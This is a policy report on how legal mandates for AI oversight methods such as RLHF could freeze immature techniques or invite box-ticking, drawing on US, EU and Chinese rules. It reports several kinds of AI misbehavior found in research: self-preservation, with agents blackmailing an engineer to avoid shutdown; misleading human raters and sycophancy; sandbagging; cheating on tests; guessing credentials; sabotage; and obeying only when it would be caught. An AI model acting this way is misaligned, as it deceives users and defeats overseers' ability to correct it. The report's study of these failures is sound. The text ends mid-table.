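# Premature standardization and checkbox compliance when AI oversight methods are required by law

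## What does it mean to require an AI oversight method by law, and what could go wrong?

An AI oversight method is a way for people, or AI systems acting for them, to judge and correct a model's behavior during training or use. Several governments now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A legislature could go further and require a particular oversight method. That would be one form of mandate, meaning any legal duty to use a method, follow a process, pass a test or publish information.

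Oversight methods are new, and nobody has shown that any of them will keep working as models grow more capable. A law that requires a particular method may fix it in place before anyone knows whether it works well enough or will last, which is premature standardization. The law may also lead to checkbox compliance, in which a company meets the checkable terms of a rule without serving the rule's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay.

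### Training on human feedback

The obvious candidate for a law requiring a specific oversight method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers already use it widely, its procedure is recognizable, and the word "human" in its name is reassuring. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay connecting AI alignment to legal theory, counts fine-tuning on human preferences among the leading ways to get models to follow human requests and values.

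A language model first learns from a large body of text to continue a prompt in a likely way. The likely continuation may be unwanted, as in Caputo's example of a prompt whose most probable completion is a recipe for anthrax. RLHF steers the model away from such answers in four steps.

1. The developer gives the model a large set of prompts and samples two or more answers to each.
2. Paid raters compare the answers and pick the one they prefer, usually following written instructions about what counts as helpful or harmful.
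3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of three points means 95%. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model until these predictions match the real choices as closely as possible.
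4. The developer trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside it.

People make judgments only in step 2. In step 4 the model produces many answers that nobody reads, and the score is used in place of the raters' opinion. A law on RLHF would therefore need to specify how many comparisons to collect, which raters to use, how accurate the reward model must be, and how much drift to allow. A law that only said "use RLHF" would leave almost all of this open.

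AI feedback replaces the raters with another model, which compares the answers, usually by following written principles. People shape the result by writing those principles instead of judging individual answers. The later steps stay much the same.

### Four kinds of mandate

The most direct mandate requires developers to use a particular method, such as a statute requiring every frontier developer to train its models with RLHF before release. China's standard on data annotation comes closest to this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting model developers' duties under the EU's AI Act, takes a softer approach. It lists specific measures against model theft, but a company may replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

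A process mandate specifies the steps a developer must follow but not the techniques it must use. Under the Code, a developer identifies a model's severe risks, analyzes each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards of its choice and repeats the process.

When the law requires a test, the result has legal consequences. The Code contains a modest example. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. One condition is that the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks check for dangerous capability.

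Laws can also require developers to publish information. A typical example is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on frontier models. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

These kinds of requirement can turn into one another. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework stating how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and then to comply with that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says it will train every model with RLHF, the company is then subject to a method mandate that it wrote itself. It can change the framework fairly easily, though, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

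### What the current laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a core template that all three share. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. New York requires more detail in the framework. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which starts in 2028 along with its framework duty. In Europe, signatories of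 the Code of Practice commit to a framework, the risk process described above, outside evaluation of most new models, and reports to the EU's AI Office before release and after serious incidents. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories in its comparison of these laws, updated in July 2026.

None of the four prescribes a training method. California's law, the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mention reinforcement learning only to define which models they cover, because the computing power spent on it counts toward the threshold. The Code of Practice comes slightly closer. It lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as one of eight examples of safety mitigations, alongside filtering the training data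 and limiting who gets access, and it requires signatories to describe their training method to the AI Office. A developer could abandon human feedback altogether without breaking any of these rules.

Under these laws, premature standardization is a worry for processes such as risk assessments and audits, and for any rules about methods that lawmakers might add later. The drafters seem to have anticipated this. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and is meant to generate evidence for future policy. The Code of Practice often requires the "state of the art" instead of a named technique, and defines that as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice. This standard is hard to fix in place because it changes as the field advances, but compliance with it is also hard to check, so inspectors will want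 more definite criteria.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A method can bind companies without appearing in a statute. Technical standards start as voluntary documents, often written by committees in which industry plays a large part, and later gain legal force.

Licensing is the most direct way to do this, because the authority can make permission to operate depend on following a standard. New York and Illinois already have laws that work similarly. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. Both statutes require the statement to give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. This is more a register than a license, since neither state ties the filing to any safety practice. But a legislature that later wanted to require an oversight method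 could adapt this mechanism.

European product law relies on a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat anyone who follows a recognized standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act, which the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces in *AI Act Documents*, extends this to general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards, meaning European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question, and a company can still prove compliance another way. But that company has to build its own case from scratch, while a competitor can cite the standard. Most companies will follow the standard, and after a few years they may rarely use the alternative.

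The Code of Practice has a weaker status than harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* attaches the presumption to harmonised standards and calls the codes voluntary tools, and the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies still have strong reasons to follow it. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it offers them less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which companies that don't sign should explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures. These companies, which include Meta, may also face more requests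 for information and for access to their models.

Courts can have a similar effect. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what the rest of the industry does is evidence of what counts as reasonable. A practice that every large developer follows, or that an official code lists, can therefore become the standard for judging a company that never agreed to it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggested in the month of the Code's release that the Code might shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. The American state laws also require each large developer to describe in writing how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the framework leaves out a common practice, a future plaintiff could use the omission as evidence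 against the developer.

### Four different failures

A binding requirement can go wrong in several ways that people tend to lump together as box-ticking. The differences matter because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, exact numerical targets leave less room for empty gestures but give a company more to game. Similarly, if regulators revise a rule often to keep it current, nobody can be sure what will count as compliance next year.

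Suppose a statute requires every frontier developer to train each model with RLHF on at least 100,000 human comparisons, show that its reward model correctly predicts at least 75% of a separate set of human choices not used to fit it, and file a report before release. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has to comply.

Two years in, Larkfield's researchers find a way of checking models that catches more dangerous behavior and needs hardly any human comparisons, but the statute still requires 100,000. Larkfield has a long contract with a rating firm, auditors who know the old procedure, and a compliance department with forms designed around it. Rather than pay to run both methods, it waits for the legislature to act. This is lock-in, the persistence of a required method after a better one exists, because changing the rule or the routines built on it is slow or costly. This can happen even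 when everyone involved is sincere. SB 53 does provide for a yearly review, in which California's Department of Technology recommends updates, but the review covers only the definitions of which models and developers fall under the law, not the duties the law imposes.

A developer can also game a test without forging anything. Suppose Larkfield's reward model predicts only 68% of the choices. A team rebuilds the test set so that more of the pairs match a good answer against an obviously terrible one, and the figure climbs to 80%. The reward model is no better at the close calls, which were the reason for the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. RLHF has the same weakness, because its last step trains a model to raise a score, and a wrong answer can score well by sounding confident.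 A regulator who sets a target for the reward model is therefore using one imperfect measure to judge another. Among the real rules, the benchmark condition in the Code of Practice is the most likely to be gamed, because a developer that wants to skip outside evaluation gains from a low score. The Code at least partly addresses this by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's full abilities and to minimize the risk of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

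Larkfield could also meet every target honestly without making its model much safer. It collects 100,000 careful comparisons, trains on them and files an accurate report. Then it trains the model for months on programming tasks, which undoes much of the effect, and releases it on a date the sales department had already chosen. This is compliance for show, because Larkfield followed the required procedure but no decision depended on it. If Larkfield then advertises the model as "trained to the government's safety standard", it is also safetywashing, which means presenting something as safety progress when it did little to reduce risk.

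The Illinois audit is the existing provision most vulnerable to checkbox compliance. In METR's reading of the statute, the auditor checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A thin framework could pass if it touched on all ten required topics and the developer followed it. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority, which makes it harder to comply only on paper.

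Last, someone uses Larkfield's model to do serious damage, the victims sue, and Larkfield's lawyers produce the report. Whether compliance protects Larkfield depends far more on the wording of the law than on the merits of the method. The report would be a defense under a safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from some liability if it followed specified practices. The three state laws contain no such general protection. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. As introduced, the bill would therefore protect a developer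 that was merely careless but met the publication condition. A developer could also satisfy that condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

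## Has any government already written human-feedback training into a standard?

China has come closest. Its national standard on data annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers the stage of RLHF in which people judge a model's answers. It sets out who may judge the answers, what instructions they need and who checks their work. It doesn't require any developer to train a model on the results.

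The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers annotation, which means attaching labels, scores or other information to data that a model will learn from. It defines "preference data annotation" as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt. According to a note, reinforcement learning and similar techniques then use the bad examples to make such answers less likely. In one sample pair in an appendix, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer declines, cites copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, while the bad one mentions how much money piracy saves and lists download sites. In another pair, a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the bad answer recommends Nanjing instead. It counts as bad because it doesn't help the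 user.

The standard has a separate category for fine-tuning annotation, in which each prompt comes with one suitable answer for the model to learn from. It also distinguishes functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Developers can do safety annotation with single answers or with comparisons, and no clause sets a minimum number of comparisons. A company could therefore comply using only single answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. For a company that does use RLHF, the standard covers the collection of answers and people's judgments about them, but not how accurate the reward model must be or how hard training may push for a high score.

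### The annotation procedure

A company starts by writing one set of rules for functional annotation and another for safety annotation. The safety rules must include examples of risky prompts and explain how to answer them. The company then trains its annotators and tests them on the relevant law, the rules, the software, risk recognition and data security. Only those who pass may annotate. It must repeat the training and testing periodically, or when the rules change substantially.

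The Standardization Administration of China divides the work among four roles. Labelers produce the annotations and reviewers check them, and nobody may do both on the same task. If labelers disagree, an arbitrator decides. A supervisor spot-checks everyone's work. The company must also verify the results, either by having annotators who didn't work on the batch check a random sample, or by running detection software and having people check a sample of its findings.

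At least one reviewer must approve every safety item. If more than 5% of the safety items fail verification, the company must discard the batch. The rule for functional annotation is stricter in one respect, because any illegal content found in a spot check voids the whole batch.

Read literally, the 5% rule compares the number of failed items with the total number of safety items, even though the company may verify only a sample and the standard sets no minimum sample size. Suppose a batch has 3,000 safety items and the company verifies 300. If half of those fail, the 150 failures are exactly 5% of 3,000, so the company can keep the batch but must correct the 150 items. An inspector would probably scale the result up to the whole batch, but the standard doesn't require that.

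Most of this is ordinary quality control, and it should catch careless or untrained labelers. It is less likely to catch errors that labelers and reviewers share. If a wrong answer sounds confident enough to fool the labeler, it may well fool a reviewer who took the same course and works from the same rules.

A broader standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services and took effect on the same day. Its section 4.3 contains a shorter version of the procedure. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the section requires companies to train and test annotators, write separate rules for the two purposes, use different people to label and review, and have someone approve every safety item. These clauses set no numerical targets for annotation.

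### What changed between the draft and the final text

In April 2024, China published a draft of the annotation standard, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates. The draft recommended that safety annotation make up at least 30% of fine-tuning data annotation. The final text recommends at least 3% of all annotation.

The draft's 30% and the final text's 3% aren't quite comparable, because the final text dropped the word "fine-tuning". In a dataset with 40,000 fine-tuning items and 60,000 preference items, the final text's 3% comes to 3,000 safety items. The draft's 30% comes to 12,000 if it applied only to fine-tuning items. But the formula printed under both clauses divides safety items by all the annotated items in the dataset, which would make the draft's figure 30,000. The final text also added a recommendation of at least 200 safety items for each type of risk.

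The checks on annotators changed too. Under the draft, evaluators would interview or quiz randomly chosen annotators, look at their work, and calculate a pass rate from random samples of the annotated data. Under the final text, the company still has to test its annotators, but evaluators read its training materials, test records and work logs instead of questioning annotators. Evaluators still try out the labeling software to see whether it keeps accurate logs, and they look for risky content in the annotated data, though the text gives no sample size or pass rate for this.

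Appendix B of GB/T 45654 takes a similar approach to annotation. According to CSET's translation, assessors review documents and logs, including at least ten sets of records such as task assignments. In a separate check, people read at least 4,000 random items of training data for each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. That sample could include annotated items, but the check tests how well the company filtered out prohibited content, so it is weak evidence of whether the annotators judged well.

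Some revisions tightened the rules. The final text now requires verifiers to come from outside the batch, and each part of the assessment now ends in a formal verdict of compliant or non-compliant. But the draft barred anyone from holding two roles in the same task, while the final text only separates labeling from review.

The reasons for these changes are unclear, and neither version gives a reason for its percentage. SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reported that the lead drafter listed planned revisions at a briefing. These included extending the standard to people who create datasets, clarifying its relationship to two sister standards, adding requirements on where data comes from and improving the verification methods. The list did not include a lower safety share. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and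 Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024) made recommendations about inconsistencies and unclear guidelines in the draft, and the drafters of the final text include companies such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud.

SESEC also described pilot trials, which the organizers expected to reveal practical problems before later revisions. Such trials are a sensible precaution against premature standardization. The size of the cut suggests that nobody had a firm estimate of the right share in 2024. If a legislature had copied the 30% into law that year, it would now have to amend the law to remove it.

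### What 3% and 200 items amount to

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, so 200 items for each makes 6,200 if each item counts toward only one risk. To follow both recommendations, a company has to meet the higher figure. The table applies the draft's 30% to the whole dataset.

| Annotations in the dataset | Draft: 30% | Final: 3% | Final: 200 items for each of 31 risks | Minimum under the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
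| 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 6,200 | 30,000 |

The 3% share sets the minimum only for datasets larger than about 207,000 annotations (6,200 divided by 0.03 is 206,667), and the 200-item figure sets it for smaller ones. For datasets under about 20,700 annotations, the final text recommends more safety items than the draft did, so the revision tightened the recommendation for very small developers while relaxing it for large ones.

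Neither number measures how a model behaves. A developer can raise the percentage without doing any extra safety work. If it has 9,000 safety items among 400,000 annotations, removing 100,000 functional items raises the safety share from 2.25% to 3%. The 200-item figure is harder to manipulate this way, but 200 rewordings of one easy question would satisfy it as well as 200 varied and difficult ones. The Standardization Administration of China does require safety data to be comprehensive and representative, which should rule out the crudest padding, but it gives no test for either quality.

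The text also gives no evidence that 3% or 200 is enough. The right amount presumably depends on what the model has already learned, how good the examples are and what training comes afterwards. A minimum can still be useful because it pushes a company to write some examples on a risk it would otherwise have ignored, such as age discrimination. GB/T 45654 separately requires at least 90% of tested outputs to be free of the listed risks.

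The assessment procedure puts little weight on either recommendation. Evaluators check the share of safety annotation, but the list of expected results sets no minimum, and the 200-item figure doesn't appear in the procedure. A company with a safety annotation share of 1% could still be judged compliant.

### What the standards mean by safety

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The first risks listed are inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and harming national security or the national image.

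CSET explains in its introduction to the draft that safety in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 drafts, calls political censorship the bottom line of the services standard. Its reasoning is that many of the standard's requirements cover only the political and discrimination groups, and some require more testing for the political one. However, the political group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography.

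A company that wrote exactly 200 items for each risk would have 1,600 on the first group and 1,800 on discrimination. None of these items would have to cover a model that deceives its users or copies itself. An earlier technical document told developers to pay attention to such dangers, along with malware and biological or chemical weapons. As Bit Wise notes, the 2024 draft of the services standard removed that passage, and the final list doesn't restore it, although a catch-all entry for illegal content might cover some requests about weapons.

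The annotation procedure would work equally well for any of these aims. Independent reviewers and a 5% limit can make annotators follow instructions more consistently, whether the instructions are to refuse to help with a bioweapon or to refuse to criticize the government. A law that required human feedback without specifying its purpose would also allow any of these aims.

### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

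The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. China's mandatory standards have numbers that begin with "GB" alone, such as GB 45438-2025, which governs how companies label AI-generated content (Inside Privacy, *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content*, 2025).

China's binding rules on annotation are in the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Article 8 requires providers that annotate data while developing their technology to write clear and workable annotation rules, assess annotation quality, check samples for accuracy and train their annotators. Article 19 requires providers to explain those rules to inspectors on request. Penalties depend on the violation, but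 the regulator can suspend a service if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The Measures don't apply to organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Article 17 also requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. GB/T 45654, a recommended standard, states that it supports filing and registration, and refers readers to GB/T 45674, also a recommended standard, for more on annotation. SESEC reported that providers who file must conduct the assessment in line with GB/T 45654 and submit a report.

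According to Bit Wise, the application includes the company's annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The authorities also get access to the model before release and run their own tests, so following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, told developers that provincial regulators often expect better scores than the standard specifies. The standard is therefore more like a minimum requirement than optional advice.

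MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 national filings for generative AI services from April 2024 to the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications or functions through a simpler procedure for products that call a model already on file. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 more national filings for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert also reported 72 for March and April, for a total of 868.

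These totals don't show how closely any company follows the annotation standard. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may use non-compliant training data and hide it from regulators. CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Companies can hide non-compliance more easily when an assessment consists mostly of reading records, though the regulators' own tests may expose a model that behaves badly.

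None of these rules defines alignment as RLHF. GB/T 45654 requires developers to treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, and mentions fine-tuning on safety annotations only as an example of how to improve it. If monitoring finds a problem after release, the developer must improve the model through "targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods". Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers that discover illegal content to correct the problem with measures such as further training, but lets them choose the technique.

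The paperwork could still cause lock-in, because a developer whose method needed little or no annotation would presumably have to explain why its application lacked annotation rules. The practice may also spread beyond China. China's industry ministry and the phone maker Vivo submitted the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sr-da-gai* (2025), a draft standard on annotation security, to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ITU's *4th Revised baseline text for X.sr-da-gai* (2025) followed by December 2025.

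## What would have been frozen if the law had defined alignment as human-feedback training?

A legislature that wanted to regulate alignment in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would very likely have picked RLHF. OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, and no other method had a comparable record. Over the next four years, developers replaced or rebuilt almost every part of the procedure. But the leading companies seem to have kept some human comparisons, so a 2023 law would probably have frozen less than its critics would fear. How much it froze would have depended on a few words in the statute.

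### How the training changed

RLHF became the standard recipe with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

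The raters were the first part of human-feedback training to change. In December 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with AI feedback based on written principles, though people still judged helpfulness.

Next, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford removed the reward model with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), published in May 2023. RLHF's last step, which weighs the score r against the penalty for drift, has an exact solution. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r gives β times the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so a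 developer can adjust the language model directly until its own probabilities predict the raters' choices. With β at 1, a model that has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B gives A a lead of 1.39 points, which means an 80% chance of winning the comparison. DPO still uses human comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

OpenAI changed the source of the score instead. It used an early form of rule-based rewards for GPT-4 in 2023, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues described the method fully in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Staff break a policy into short statements about an answer, such as "it refuses" or "it lectures the user". A model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and OpenAI adds a weighted sum of the estimates to the ordinary reward. When the policy changes, staff edit the statements rather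 than commission thousands of new comparisons.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI went further and taught the model the policy itself. They gave a model the relevant policy and a prompt, and collected answers in which it reasoned through the policy before replying. A second model filtered these answers. The researchers then removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining answers, so that it had to recall the policy. Next they used reinforcement learning, with a judge model that could read the policy. Nobody had to write or label the answers by hand.

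Meanwhile, training on automatically checked answers was growing quickly. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct, and the reward can be based on that alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero this way in early 2025 and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without a learned reward model. This training teaches skill rather than values, and DeepSeek still used learned preferences to make its main R1 model's answers helpful and harmless. But a developer that spends months on such training needs alignment methods whose effects last through it.

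### What raters can't supply

Developers had reason to look for cheaper, faster alternatives to RLHF, which also has limits that more money doesn't remove. Casper, Davies and colleagues catalogued them in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), separating problems that better practice could fix from those inherent in the method. They recommended using RLHF as one safeguard among several and proposed that developers disclose how they apply it.

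A rater can't reward quality that he or she can't recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people a few minutes to check answers to hard questions. After RLHF the model was no more accurate, but it was more persuasive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. As models take on work that few people can check in a few minutes, or at all, this problem gets worse. (Whether AI judges do better is a separate question.)

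Raters also disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the imaginary statute's 75% accuracy target for Larkfield might have required a reward model to match the raters better than they matched each other. RLHF does not preserve disagreement among raters, even when the reward model records it correctly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A well-fitted reward model scores A 0.41 points higher than B. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

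Spizzirri (2026) extends the philosophical version of this argument in *The Specification Trap*. Following Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights is the right one. He applies the argument to written principles as well as to RLHF, and says the danger is "closure", the point at which a specification stops updating. His premise about values is contested, but his conclusion applies to statutes even without it, because a legislature can misjudge which method will last even if human values are perfectly consistent.

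Finally, people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Less than two years later, this tendency caused problems in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

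On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI gave its first explanation a day later in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of May 2 identified the signal as a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click under an answer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's conclusion that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

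A small example with made-up scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives honest criticism 2 points and flattery 1, so training favors honest criticism. If users' thumbs-up clicks then add 2 points to flattery and none to criticism, the totals become 2 for criticism and 3 for flattery. Training now favors flattery, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

The buttons may not have been the only cause. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself but the combination may have caused the problem.

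OpenAI had some warning before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some human testers felt the model was slightly off, even though nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. But the automated tests missed the problem, a sample of users who tried the new version rated it well, and the company released it.

This case is awkward for a law requiring human feedback because the faulty update used more human feedback than its predecessor, and the feedback came from real users instead of paid contractors. A developer could have told an inspector that the update improved compliance. The users who approved of the update in the trial were also expressing a preference, so they were poorly placed to catch a fault that consisted of pleasing them.

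### From chatbots to agents

The next failure occurred in situations that the training had not covered. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas as agents that could use tools and act without step-by-step instructions. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

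*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, attributes the misbehavior to Claude 4's alignment data, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat-based RLHF with no tool use. That data had been enough for a chatbot, but when the same model became an agent, it apparently fell back on what it had absorbed from the internet about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell only slightly before leveling off, so more of the same data would have done little good.

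The researchers then tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model resisted similar temptations, chosen by an AI judge, lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from RLHF worked even less well, because that model was bad at identifying proper conduct in such situations. Transcripts that also gave ethical reasons for the decision lowered the rate to about 3%. A larger set of these lowered it to about 1%, as did a set one twenty-eighth that size in which the model faced no temptation itself but advised users who did.

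They also trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results don't prove that human feedback was useless for agents. Anthropic could have asked raters to compare agents' actions too, and Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The original training failed because its examples covered the wrong situations. A 2023 statute would have had no reason to mention agents, so Claude 4's chat-based training would have complied with it.

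By 2026 the public descriptions of training had changed as well. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) mentioned RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions neither and describes training aimed at the values in the constitution. But Anthropic still employs crowd workers to choose between answers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026), written for the EU, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without specifying whose preferences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using many varied examples to teach the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. Those passages don't mention human feedback, though OpenAI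 may well still use it.

The newer methods fail too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some training exercises in computer use accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that the behavior spread to other exercises. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

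Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that RLHF, training on constitutions and deliberative alignment share a flaw. Reinforcement learning can teach a rule only by penalizing violations, they point out, and it penalizes only those that someone or something notices. It therefore can't favor a model that always obeys over one that obeys whenever it would be caught. If a model can complete some tasks only by breaking a rule unnoticed, training will even favor the model that does so. For the most important rules, they would remove the forbidden option altogether, for example by denying the model access to a file.

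This argument is about what training rewards and doesn't establish how any particular model behaves. In one OpenAI test that tempted models to cheat on very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Baum and colleagues would answer that Astra may have recognized the test, and OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use. If Baum and colleagues are right, a legislature that replaced "RLHF" with the newest training method in 2026 would have kept the same weakness in the law, while a law about access controls might do more.

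### Three wordings of a 2023 law

In January 2023, the legislature could have passed a law saying that frontier developers "shall use RLHF", "shall train on human preferences", or "shall use state-of-the-art alignment methods". Any of these wordings would have let a developer add another method, but the table shows that they differ on whether a developer could use that method *instead* of RLHF.

| Method used instead of RLHF | "Shall use RLHF" | "Shall train on human preferences" | "Shall use state-of-the-art alignment methods" |
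|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human comparisons | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
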